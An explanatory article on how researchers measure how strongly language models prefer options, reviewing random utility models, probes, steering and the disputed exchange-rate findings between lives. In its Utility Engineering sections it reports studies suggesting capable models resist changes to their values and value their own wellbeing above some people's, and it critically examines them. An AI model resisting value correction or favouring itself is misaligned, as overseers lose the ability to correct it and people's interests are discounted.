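# Whether language models internally encode how strongly they prefer one option over another

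## What preference strength means and how it can be measured

Preference strength is how much more an agent favours one option than another, not just which one it favours. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure it in people for about a century, and researchers now apply their methods to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and that text often settles a choice, such as which of two tasks to take up, which policy to recommend, or whose instruction to follow when a developer and a user want different things. Here, saying that a model prefers an option describes its choices and implies nothing about feelings.

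Suppose a researcher offers a model two tasks, writing a poem or solving an equation, and tells it to do whichever it likes. The model writes the poem. Saying that the model prefers the poem could mean that it picked the poem this once, or that it picks the poem reliably, in ninety-nine runs out of a hundred, whichever task is listed first. It could also mean that the model represents the poem as much better than the equation, with some quantity in its computation that is much higher for the poem.

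How consistently a model chooses an option can differ from how strongly it prefers that option. A model that followed the rule "if one option is creative, take it" would pick the poem every time without representing how much better the poem is. A model with a large internal gap between the two options could still choose inconsistently if the rest of its computation were noisy enough. The difference matters when something else favours the other option. If the developer's standing instructions ask for equations, a model with a slight preference for poems should follow them, but one with a strong preference might not. An observer who knows only that a model chose poems 99 times in 100 cannot tell whether its preference is slight or strong.

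### Order and distance

In decision theory, an option's utility is a number that represents how desirable the option is to an agent. An ordinal utility function records only the order of the options. If a model ranks a poem above an equation and the equation above a spreadsheet, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 300, 2 and 1, because the distances between the numbers have no meaning. A cardinal utility function also records how large the gaps between options are relative to one another.

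Measuring how much someone prefers one option to another takes more evidence than a ranking, and the classic source is a choice between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. She can have either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two, and the chance of Cardiff is varied until she does not mind which she gets. If she reaches that point when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok then scores 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5.

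The second scale is the first multiplied by 4, with 1 added, and neither is more correct. Any cardinal scale can be shifted and stretched this way, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit put different numbers on the same temperatures. The ratios between gaps stay the same, so on both scales the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

A utility of 0.9 carries no information on its own, since rescaling could turn it into 90 or −4 without changing the preferences it represents. Utilities also can't be compared across agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people can have the same preferences over every option and lottery even if one finds some options excellent and others torture, while the other finds them all much alike. Likewise, utilities can't be compared between two language models, or between two separately fitted scales for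 one model, without a common unit.

### Scales fitted to noisy choices

Most researchers who measure preference strength in language models infer it from inconsistent answers instead of from choices between gambles. When a model is asked the same question many times, with the options swapped or the wording changed, its answers vary. Random utility models treat this variation as noise added to a stable value for each option. The closer two values are, the more often the noise reverses the choice, so the rate of reversals can be used to measure how far apart the values are.

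The psychologist L. L. Thurstone introduced the oldest such model in 1927. At the moment of choice, each option's utility is a random draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the option with the higher draw wins. The difference between two independent draws also follows a bell curve, with mean μA − μB and variance σA² + σB². The chance that A wins is therefore

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

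where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this formula in a study of 500 outcomes. They described two states of the world, made the model answer only "A" or "B", put the pair in both orders, and adjusted the μs and σs until the predicted choice rates matched the observed ones.

The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, gives each option a positive score π and sets the chance that A wins at πA / (πA + πB). Multiplying every score by the same constant changes none of the probabilities, as *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) notes. Writing s for the logarithm of π turns the rule into

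log [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = sA − sB

so the log-odds of a choice equal a difference of scores.

In both Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model, the win rate for a single pair measures strength divided by noise. Suppose the poem wins 84% of the time. In Thurstone's model, a gap of 1 with a combined noise of 1 (the square root in the formula) gives Φ(1), which is 84%, and so does a gap of 10 with a noise of 10. A language model that favours the poem enormously but erratically therefore produces the same win rate as one that favours it slightly and steadily. The Bradley-Terry model has no noise term, so 84% means odds of 5.3 to 1 and a gap of 1.67, but it assumes that every pair has the same amount of noise.

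A third option lets a researcher test whether preferences fit on one scale. If A beats B and B beats C, each in 84% of trials, and the noise is the same throughout, Thurstone's model puts A two units above C and predicts that A will beat C in 97.7% of trials (Bradley-Terry predicts 96.6%). A result near 97% would support a single scale, and a result of 80% would count against it. If each option has its own noise level, the researcher needs more options. Five options make ten pairs, and once the researcher has chosen a zero and a unit, the model has eight free parameters to fit ten choice rates, so the data can begin to show which options are noisier. No number of comparisons can determine the unit, because doubling every μ and every σ leaves every probability unchanged.

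Unanimous results are worse, because any finite gap implies some chance of a loss. If the poem wins all hundred comparisons, a larger gap always fits slightly better. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) describes the extreme case of an item that wins every comparison, whose best-fitting score is plus infinity. According to a theorem in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022), finite and unique scores exist only if a chain of wins leads from every option to every other, where each option in the chain beat the next at least once.

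The size of the gap then has to be estimated from comparisons with the options in between. If the poem beats an essay, the essay beats a summary, and the summary beats the equation, each 84% of the time, then with equal noise the poem sits 3 units above the equation. Thurstone's model predicts that the poem would lose about one in 740 direct contests with the equation. A hundred straight wins would therefore be expected whether the gap was 3 or 30. Fitting software often keeps scores finite by penalising large ones, and where no chain of such comparisons links two options, the penalty determines the gap between them.

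### How far to trust the noise

Everything so far depends on an assumption about how the noise is distributed, which choices alone cannot check. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that without such an assumption, even the order of two options is uncertain. If the utility of x minus the utility of y is +1 in three runs out of four and −5 in the fourth, x wins 75% of the time, although y is better by half a unit on average. Thurstone's model rules this out only because its bell curves are symmetric.

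People tend to decide faster when one option is much better, so their response times carry information about preference strength that their choices alone do not. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, give the example of Anne and Bob, who both choose $40 in two weeks over $25 today. If Anne takes five seconds and Bob takes ten, Anne's preference for waiting is probably stronger. In their data on choices about risk, delay and sharing, response times peaked where a person was close to indifferent. An ordinary language model that must answer with one letter does the same amount of computation for an easy pair as for a hard one, so its response time does not indicate preference strength.

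Before producing each token, a language model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It picks token i with a probability proportional to exp(ui/τ), where ui is the logit and τ is the temperature, a setting that makes the output more or less random. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that this rule is exactly a random utility model, with the logits as utilities and the temperature as the scale of the noise. The log-odds of answering "A" over "B" are (uA − uB)/τ, so a logit gap of 2 at temperature 2 gives the same choice rate as a gap of 1 at temperature 1. As in other random utility models, the choice rate alone can't separate preference strength from noise, but here the experimenter sets the noise. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, the experimenter can also read the gap directly.

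Results from Buchanan and Foster cast doubt on whether that gap measures preference strength. They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and risk. The order of preference was consistent, since every model favoured more return and less risk, and choices within triples of portfolios nearly always agreed with one another. However, the size of the preference changed when it should not have. Adding a third portfolio that is worse than both others should not affect the odds between those two, but it did in every model. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, averaged 0.122 on an index where 1 means no shift. A single comparison with that score would mean a change of about 2.7 in the log-odds, enough to turn an even choice into 94 to 6.

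The scale also differed between models, with one unit of the same fitted utility corresponding to 1.48 logits in Gemma 4 31B but 0.04 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When the two portfolios were identical, several models put almost all the probability on one label, so the researchers ran each pair in both orders and took half the difference. A logit gap is clearly a degree of something, but in these tests its size depended on the model and on the other options offered. The models answered only about investments and without reasoning first, so the figures may not carry over to other choices.

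A model's preferences may not fit on a single scale. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, atomic half-lives, and people a runaway car might kill. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders. If a model's choices come from one scale with the same kind of noise on every option, then whenever it tends to choose A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The data broke this rule by more than chance allows for nearly every combination of model and subject. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and, by a wide margin, the old woman rather than the athlete.

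Part of this result is consistent with Thurstone's model. If each option has its own σ, a very noisy A can beat C less often than a steady B does, which breaks the rule without a second scale. But Thurstone's model cannot produce a loop like the one in GPT-OSS, because the favourite in every pair is the option with the higher mean, and A's mean cannot be above B's, B's above C's and C's above A's. Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model's answers mix several orderings, each consistent in itself, and their mixture often predicted unseen choices better than a single ordering did. Where this holds, an 84% choice rate could combine many runs that strongly favour A with a few that strongly favour B, and the fitted gap would describe neither group. For Gemma 4 31B's moral choices, however, one ordering was enough.

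### Reading and changing a model's internal state

Researchers who have a model's parameters can also examine the computation that produces its answer. When a model processes text, it turns each token into a list of numbers, typically a few thousand long, and passes the list through dozens of layers. Each layer uses the list to compute an output, which is added to the list. The running total is called the residual stream, and the numbers computed along the way are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into logits for the next token. If the model computes how good the poem is and uses that to choose its answer, the information has to pass through these activations.

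A linear probe is the simplest instrument for reading them. It is a weighted sum,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where the xs are activations and the ws are weights that the researcher fits. To build a probe for utility, one shows the model a few thousand tasks, records the activations for each at a chosen layer and token, and finds the weights that bring the sum closest to utilities already fitted to the model's choices. Then one tries the probe on tasks held back from the fitting. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, obtained what they call a preference vector in this way. The weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, and tasks that lie further along it score higher. Earlier probes have read syntax, sentiment, truthfulness and a model's own uncertainty, according to the review of such work in *Low-Resource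 Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026).

One can also train a probe on pairs. *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sets the log-odds that a model ranks one word above another equal to a weighted sum of the difference between the two words' activations. This is the Bradley-Terry model with scores computed from the network's activations. Such a probe can output a number of any size, even though its training data record only which option won. A graded output is therefore not enough to show a graded preference, since a large output may only mean that the case was easy to classify. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, adds that a linear probe on pairs amounts to giving each option a score and subtracting one from the other. It will produce a consistent ranking even if the real preferences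 are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

Pairwise tests are easy to get wrong, and Kirin's paper corrects its own first version. That version reported that a small network reading the activations picked the better of two replies 95.2% of the time, but the better reply always came first in the test. In a rerun on the full test set, the network scored 94.9% in that order, 19.2% with the replies swapped, and 64.7% when Kirin averaged its scores over both orders. A linear probe fell from 84.5% to 61.5% after Kirin kept the same pairs from appearing in both the training and test data and fixed how the code cut long conversations. Kirin's probes learned from labels that people supplied, so they measure how well a model's activations reflect people's preferences rather than the model's own.

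Even a sound probe can detect information that the model does not use. Activations at the end of a task description encode facts such as its language and rough length, and a probe can recover these whether or not they affect the model's choice. Tang and colleagues trained probes on harmless comparisons, such as happy against sad, and then applied them to countries. In Mistral, the probe ranked Europe above Africa, although the model declined to answer when asked. The ranking is good evidence of an association in the activations, but because Mistral made no choice to compare it with, it is weak evidence of a preference that would affect the model's choices.

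A probe may detect how a model describes an option rather than how it evaluates it. Gilg and colleagues illustrate the difference with ice cream, which a model may represent as cold or as good. If a model usually favours maths tasks, a probe that detects only "this is a maths task" will predict the model's utilities fairly well without capturing how good the task is to the model. The usual safeguard is a text baseline, in which the researcher feeds the same text to a separate encoder, a model that summarises a passage's content as a list of numbers, and fits the same kind of probe to those numbers. The encoder takes no part in the choice, so whatever its probe predicts comes from content alone. If the probe on the model's own activations does no better, description is enough to explain its accuracy. If it does better, that supports evaluation but doesn't prove it, because the encoder may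 be poor or the larger model may represent the task's content in finer detail.

Steering tests whether the model uses the probe's direction when it chooses. The researcher adds a multiple of that direction to the residual stream while the model reads the words of one option, then records which option the model picks. A careful researcher tries several positive and negative multiples and repeats the procedure with a random direction of the same length, since any large enough disturbance will change the output somehow. If the steered option's share of choices rises steadily with the multiple and the random direction has no effect, the probe's direction can influence choice. It is harder to tell how much it does so without steering, because steering may push the activations to values they never reach on their own.

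### Five tests for a claim about strength

These difficulties suggest five things to ask of any experiment that claims to have found preference strength inside a model.

1. Is the target a degree and not a label? The reading should predict a graded quantity, such as a fitted utility or a choice rate, and the researcher should score it on how well it matches the grades. A common measure called AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, can reach a perfect 1.0 when the distances between scores are meaningless.

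2. Does it beat a baseline that sees only the text? The baseline should get everything that the model got, including any instructions placed before the task. The comparison is most informative within a single topic, or on topics missing from the training data, where spotting a maths task no longer helps.

3. Does it move when the preference moves? A researcher can change what a model favours with a prompt, with a persona (the character that the model plays) or with further training, and leave the task itself alone. The description "maths task" stays true throughout. An evaluation should shift, and by an amount that matches the change in choices.

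4. Does intervening on it change choices? A direction that works like a switch can pass this test and still carry no information about degree, so the effect should grow with the size of the push. A utility that predicts every choice can also fail here, if the model reaches its answers by some other route.

5. Can its size be compared across pairs? A gap of 2 between the poem and the equation ought to go with the same choice rate, and the same resistance to a contrary instruction, as a gap of 2 between any other two tasks. It is no help that a linear probe's gaps add up neatly. The probe gives each option one score, so the gap from A to C equals the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C whatever the model is like, and only the model's behaviour can show whether equal gaps mean equal strength.

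## Utilities fitted to choices, and exchange rates between lives

The best-known attempt to quantify a language model's preferences is *Utility Engineering*, which Mazeika and colleagues released in February 2025 and revised for the NeurIPS conference later that year. They argued that language models have value systems that nobody designed, and that these become more coherent as models become more capable. They used 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's to a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question presented two outcomes as observations about the world and asked the model which implied state of the world it would prefer.

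The researchers put these questions to 23 models, 18 of them open-weight. All date from 2024 or earlier, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B among the most capable. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, so they asked about only 8,965, 20 times each, with ten answers in each order. Their software picked the pairs as it went along, favouring outcomes it had compared least and whose utilities looked close. The researchers then fitted Thurstone's model to the answers, estimating a mean and a variance for each outcome, or 1,000 parameters in total.

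### How well one scale fits

In 92.0% of the pairs that the researchers held back to test the fit, GPT-4o usually chose the outcome with the higher fitted utility. A simulated responder that answered "A" or "B" at random scored 50.3%. GPT-4o was also decisive, giving an average of 90.3% of its answers on a pair to the same outcome. The random responder averaged 58.7%, which is about what 20 coin tosses produce, since they seldom split evenly. Loops like the one that Chawla and colleagues found in GPT-OSS 20B made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.76 with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that the researchers used to measure capability.

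These results rule out random answering, but the 92% measures only which option the model prefers, not how strongly. The researchers turned each choice rate into a single winner before scoring it, so a pair that GPT-4o split 55 to 45 counted the same as one it split 100 to 0. Cubing every fitted utility would change all the gaps between them but not their order, so the accuracy would stay at 92%. In the February version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues plotted a more informative score, cross-entropy, which penalizes predicted choice rates more the further they are from the observed ones. This score also improved with capability. They changed their definition of utility from cardinal in February to ordinal in the NeurIPS version.

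Two of their other experiments test the size of the gaps more directly. One used lotteries, a classic method for measuring people's utilities. If utilities are cardinal, the utility of a 50% chance of $100 should be halfway between the utilities of $100 and $0. The researchers fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the prizes, weighted by their chances. The error shrank as models became more capable, with a correlation of −0.87. The same happened when the models had to judge the chances themselves, as with the winner of a coming election. This is evidence about distances, because stretching the scale unevenly would spoil the match. But some of the improvement may only reflect better ranking. A model that merely ranks each lottery somewhere between its best and worst prizes will have a moderate error, and an erratic small model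 may not do even that.

The other experiment described futures in which one of the model's preferences between two outcomes had reversed. More capable models tended to rate such a future lower when the fitted gap between the outcomes was larger. The researchers presented this as a warning that larger models are less willing to have their values changed. The result is also encouraging for measuring preference strength, because the gaps predicted something besides the choices used to fit them. But the models gave these ratings through the same "A" or "B" questions, so the result does not show that the gaps matter outside that format.

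### Probes on Llama models

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for these utilities inside the models. They gave a model the text of one outcome at a time and used linear probes to turn its activations into a mean and a variance for that outcome. They trained the probes on the model's choices, using the same Thurstone formula, and tested how well these means and variances predicted its choices.

They reported the probe's accuracy at the best layer for three Llama models. It was close to chance for the 1-billion-parameter model, higher for the 8-billion model, and approached the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the choices for the 70-billion model. In the larger Llama and Qwen models, the probe's error also fell from the early layers to the later ones. Each outcome appeared on its own, so the probe used information that was present before any comparison and could not have read off a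 choice the model had already made.

The improvement with size has at least two explanations besides an emerging internal utility. Small models choose inconsistently, so their choices contain little pattern for a probe to learn. Larger models also represent almost everything in more detail, including whether a sentence describes a disaster or a household object. That information alone would predict many of the choices among these 500 outcomes. A text-only baseline would show how many, but the paper does not report one. Another useful check would be to train a probe on the small model's activations to predict the large model's utilities. If it succeeded, the probe would be relying on information about what the outcomes are like, not on how the large model values them.

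The study also lacks a steering test, so the results do not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The accuracy figure again measures only how often the probe predicts the preferred option, not whether the gap between its scores for two options matches the strength of the preference. Gilg and colleagues later ran both a text baseline and a steering test on preferences between tasks.

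### Open-ended answers and incentives

If fitted utilities describe something general about a model, they should also predict its answers when it isn't choosing between two listed options. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire if it could save only one. They fitted utilities to the possible answers and counted how often the model named the one with the highest utility. The share rose with capability, to just over 60% for the largest models.

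That is well above chance if there are more than a few possible answers, and it links two different ways of asking. But it gives little evidence of how strong the preference is, because a favourite counts the same whether it is barely ahead or far ahead. A graded test would check whether the model names its favourite more often when the gap to the runner-up is wide. Fame could also explain part of the match, since a model might both name a painting and choose it in pairs because it is well known.

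The researchers also changed one model's utilities and repeated the test. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. The model then named its highest-utility option in 30.0% of open questions, down from 36.6% before training. They took this as a sign that the model still used its utilities. The support is modest because both figures are low, and because the training adjusted the whole network, the result cannot show which internal quantity produced the answers.

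In an online discussion of the February paper, one critic objected that no painting was ever at risk, that people ask such questions for fun or in questionnaires, and that a model can tell it is not in a burning museum. Mazeika replied that what a language model says is effectively what it does, so a free-form answer is a reasonable first test. Another reader listed behaviors that "willing to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life" would ordinarily suggest, such as giving lopsided military advice, weighting charities by nationality, or tolerating more deaths among American employees, none of which the experiments tested.

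In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether fitted utilities affect how well a model works. They first repeated the measurement on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were policy proposals and lives saved, with the lives sorted by religion, animal species or nationality. On held-out pairs, the fitted utilities predicted the choice 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every combination of model and subject. The coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found in GPT-4o, a 2024 model, therefore also appears in newer models.

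The models then did writing tasks framed as competitions: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. If a model's piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models judged the pieces without seeing which outcome was at stake. Pieces written for a top-third outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit.

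The judges could detect differences in quality. Pieces written with a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons against pieces written from the same prompt without it. When the prize would fund something harmful, the pieces won only 40.5% of comparisons against those written with no prize. So the models had room to improve and sometimes responded to what the prize was, but their fitted utilities did not predict when. Utility gaps predicted the models' choices well but had no detectable effect on how well they wrote. A slight benefit is still possible, since the interval does not rule one out. In three of the four subjects, even the bottom-third outcome saved lives, which may have made the contrast small.

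### How an exchange rate is computed

An exchange rate expresses a difference in utility as a quantity. If a model is equally likely to choose to save ten lives in one country or one life in another, the rate is ten to one. In principle, a researcher could find this rate without cardinal utilities by keeping one option fixed and raising the number in the other until the model switched, much as the traveller's lottery varies the chance of Cardiff.

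Mazeika and colleagues estimated the rates from curves instead. They first fitted a separate utility to each outcome of the form "N units of X". Then, for each good X, they fitted a line to those utilities against the logarithm of the number:

U(N) = a·ln N + b

Here b is the utility of a single unit, because ln 1 is 0, and a sets how quickly utility rises with quantity. Every doubling adds the same amount of utility, so going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

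If two countries have the same slope a, then N₁ lives in the first match N₂ lives in the second when

a·ln N₁ + b₁ = a·ln N₂ + b₂

and rearranging gives

N₁ / N₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / a)

The difference b₂ − b₁ is the preference strength when one life in each country is at stake. Suppose it is 0.693, with a combined noise of 1 in Thurstone's formula. The model will then choose the second country's life in 76% of one-against-one comparisons. The exchange rate still depends on the slope:

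| Slope a | Choice rate, one life against one | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 76% | 2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 4 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 76% | 10 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 76% | 32 to 1 |

The preference between nationalities is the same in every row, and only the response to the number of people saved differs. A rate of ten to one could therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities, or from a mild one combined with a weak response to numbers. Readers can't tell which from the rate unless the slope is reported too.

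Small errors matter for the same reason. If the true slope is 0.3 and the estimate is off by 0.05 either way, the estimated rate ranges from about 7 to 16. Errors in the utilities are also magnified in the rate. The researchers dropped goods whose fitted line had a mean squared error above 0.05, and they report that most fits were very close. For a good just inside that limit, the points would typically miss the line by 0.22. At a slope of 0.3, an error of that size in the gap would roughly double the rate, although errors at different quantities partly cancel.

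When two countries have different slopes, no single exchange rate exists between lives in them. For example, if they have the same b but slopes of 0.3 and 0.4, one life in either country has the same utility as one life in the other, but 1,000 lives in the country with the 0.4 slope have the same utility as 10,000 in the other. A published rate must therefore be either an average across quantities or the rate at one chosen quantity.

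### The published rates

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Nigeria ranked highest of the eleven countries in their chart, followed by Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They also found that about ten Christian lives matched one atheist life. The February version of the paper gave a milder example of two lives in Norway for one in Tanzania. Mazeika and colleagues noted that a model may deny valuing one nationality above another when asked directly, and concluded that only large-scale analysis of its choices reveals the ranking.

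They also compared how much GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of particular individuals, measured in years of healthy life. It appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some well-known people. The charted amounts ran from about a tenth of a year to ten years, so the largest was about 100 times the smallest. The chart of exchange rates, however, spans eight powers of ten, so its most extreme values must come from extending the fitted lines well beyond any amount the model compared.

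The critic who raised the burning museum also tried part of this experiment on GPT-4o mini, a smaller model. Years of life were worth much more when they went to "you" than when they went to "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". They were worth even less when the wording described the same kind of AI assistant but left out "you". The model may not have been treating "you" as an AI, in which case its answers are poor evidence of selfishness.

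### The dispute over wording

The same critic's main objection was that the question was ambiguous. The original prompt offered, for example, 600 Christians or 500 Muslims saved from terminal illness, but did not say what happened to the other group. A model might take this as a choice between two pieces of news rather than a decision about whom to save.

Given a choice between saving one Muslim from terminal illness and receiving $30 to spend, GPT-4o mini picked the money with 68% probability when the options were in one order. It explained that the money would bring it a tangible benefit, without mentioning that somebody would die. Mazeika could not reproduce this and found that the model chose to save the person more than 95% of the time. When the critic tried again, the probabilities varied widely between runs, sometimes favouring the money by about 60% to 40% and sometimes the life by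 about 90% to 10%.

The critic then reran the exchange-rate experiments on GPT-4o with the released code, once with the original wording and once with each option stating both who would be saved and who would die. In the new wording, one option saved 600 Christians while 500 Muslims died, and the other saved the 500 Muslims while the 600 Christians died.

| Value of one life in GPT-4o's choices | Original wording | Both consequences stated |
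|---|---|---|
| Nigerian (Japanese = 1) | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American (Japanese = 1) | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim (atheist = 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian (atheist = 1) | 0.17 | 0.73 |

About 6.2 American lives matched one Japanese life with the original wording, but only 1.7 did with the new wording. The number of Christian lives that matched one atheist life fell from 5.9 to 1.4. The order stayed the same in both cases. Even the figures for the original wording are noticeably lower than the published "roughly ten", although Mazeika said that his team's repeated runs gave nearly identical rates.

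The drop has two possible causes, which the rates alone can't separate. Spelling out the deaths may have weakened the preference between groups. It may also have made the model respond more to numbers, by stating each number twice, once as people saved and once as people dying. That stronger response would mean a steeper slope, which by the formula above would bring the rates closer to one even if the preference between groups had not changed.

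Mazeika replied that the difference was to be expected, because his team had meant the model to compare states of the world against an assumed baseline, and a question that adds deaths describes different states. The critic answered that this weakened the moral interpretation of the results. For instance, news that an American has been saved from malaria also implies that an American caught malaria, which is unusual and might mean there is an outbreak. A model could rate that news lower than the same news about a Nigerian without valuing American lives less. Mazeika said this did not apply to terminal illness, which occurs everywhere, and that the exchange rates hardly changed when the team tried the phrase "who would otherwise die". The critic pointed out that the released code generated the published chart from the version without that phrase.

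The critic's interpretation is more convincing. If the utilities describe reactions to news, they are not trade-off weights on lives, and "willing to trade ten American lives for one Japanese life" misdescribes them. Mazeika accepted part of the point, agreeing that the models do not contain a single utility function. He also said, without giving figures, that the exchange rates moved much closer to one when models reasoned before answering, and he compared answering without and with reasoning to fast and slow thinking in people. If he is right, the steep ranking is a feature of immediate answers, and a model that reasons first might show little of it.

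### Position bias and forced choice

Other readers pointed out that models often favour the first option, or the second, regardless of what it is. In several examples, an option's position affected the answer more than its content did. One reader replied that this does not contradict Thurstone's model, since position is another source of variance in each option's utility. That defence doesn't quite work, because Thurstone's noise is random and independent for each option, while a bias towards answering "A" pushes every answer in the same direction.

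Mazeika and colleagues give a different defence of their own in the NeurIPS version. They argue that a model which always answers "A" is expressing indifference in a format that offers no other way to do so. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, and across many models this made the fitted utilities more accurate on held-out pairs. In one of their examples, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, but it reliably chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when the amount was $1,000.

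This is good evidence that the model's preferences are orderly underneath the bias, but it does not show that "always A" means exact indifference. Suppose the log-odds of an answer are the sum of a preference worth 1 and a lean towards "A" worth 5. Without the lean, the model would choose its preferred option 73% of the time. With the lean, it chooses that option 99.8% of the time when it is listed as A and 1.8% of the time when it is listed as B. The average is 51%, which makes a moderate preference look like almost none. In the car example, "always A" may only mean that the preference was too weak to overcome the lean. Averaging over the two orders generally recovers which option the model prefers, but it can distort how strong the preference is.

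Forced choice can also make a preference look more important than it is. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test with the same countries that Mazeika and colleagues used. A model rated how it valued lives from two countries, either on a five-point scale whose midpoint meant equal value or on a four-point scale with no midpoint. Scores were more uniform across countries on the five-point scale, and a hierarchy returned on the four-point scale. A model could choose the midpoint because it has no preference, or because its training taught it to say that all lives are equal.

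### Newer models and other contexts

A blogger later used the exchange-rate method on models from 2025 to compare lives by race, sex, religion and immigration status. Most of the models again showed large gaps between groups. GPT-5's choices implied nearly equal values for the lives of most racial groups, but only about a twentieth of that value for white people's lives. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar results. Grok 4 Fast was the only model tested that came close to treating people of every race and sex equally.

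In that rerun, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest of all the immigration categories, at more than 40 times the value of native-born Americans, and "illegal aliens" second from last. A reader of the results observed that the two phrases describe largely the same people, so a utility attached to those people could not be near both the top and the bottom. The fitted number seems to depend heavily on the tone of the phrase, not just the outcome it describes, which makes the exchange rates hard to take at face value.

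The checks in the original study would not have caught this kind of instability. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, changed the punctuation and option labels, rephrased the request and placed it after long logs of unrelated programming work. None of these changes gave the model a different reason to care about the answer. The utilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini correlated strongly across these versions, but halving every gap between utilities would leave the correlation at 1, so it can't show that preference strength held steady. The correlations also cover a wide mix of outcomes, so large differences, such as that between a disaster and a gift, can hide changes in the smaller gaps between similar outcomes.

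Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, made a more realistic change by placing the question inside a writing task. The model had to choose between two outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. It also faced the choice with no writing task. It could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering. The researchers tested five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 outcomes.

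The categories kept the same broad order across all five contexts, but rankings within a category changed considerably, and exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. That could turn a rate of 2 to 1 into almost 5 to 1, or reverse it to 0.8 to 1. The rates shifted even though the models reasoned first, so reasoning does not seem to give a model a single fixed set of weights, even if it brings the average rate closer to 1. The underlying change in preference may be smaller than the factor suggests, because at a slope of 0.3, a change of only 0.27 in the utility gap multiplies a rate by 2.47.

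Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare 15 countries on six traits, such as which has better "vibes" and which is more democratic. For each trait, they compared the answers between every pair of contexts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answers significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, did so in 15. In the original study, more capable models were more coherent. Both findings can be true, since a capable model may rank countries consistently within each context but differently from one context to another.

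Researchers usually fit utilities to answers to a plain question with no writing task. In that format, all five models leaned further towards richer countries than they did on average across the contexts. Their answers to the plain question depended on the format as much as their answers in a video script did.

The evidence therefore supports a separate scale for each format rather than one set of weights that a model applies across formats. Within a format, fitted utilities predict over 90% of choices in both old and new models. When the format changes, a model's ranking of very different outcomes mostly stays the same, but the amount by which it favours one group's lives over another's changes. An exchange rate measured with one wording is weak evidence about the trade-off the same model would make in a hospital's triage notes or a military briefing.

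## Trade-off weights inferred from decisions and dilemmas

A trade-off weight is how much one consideration matters relative to another in a choice. Exchange rates between lives are trade-off weights estimated from questions about abstract outcomes. Researchers can instead give a model practical decisions, such as whether to treat a patient, and infer the weights that best explain its choices. If those weights describe something general about the model, they should also predict its decisions in new cases.

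### Fitting the costs of medical errors

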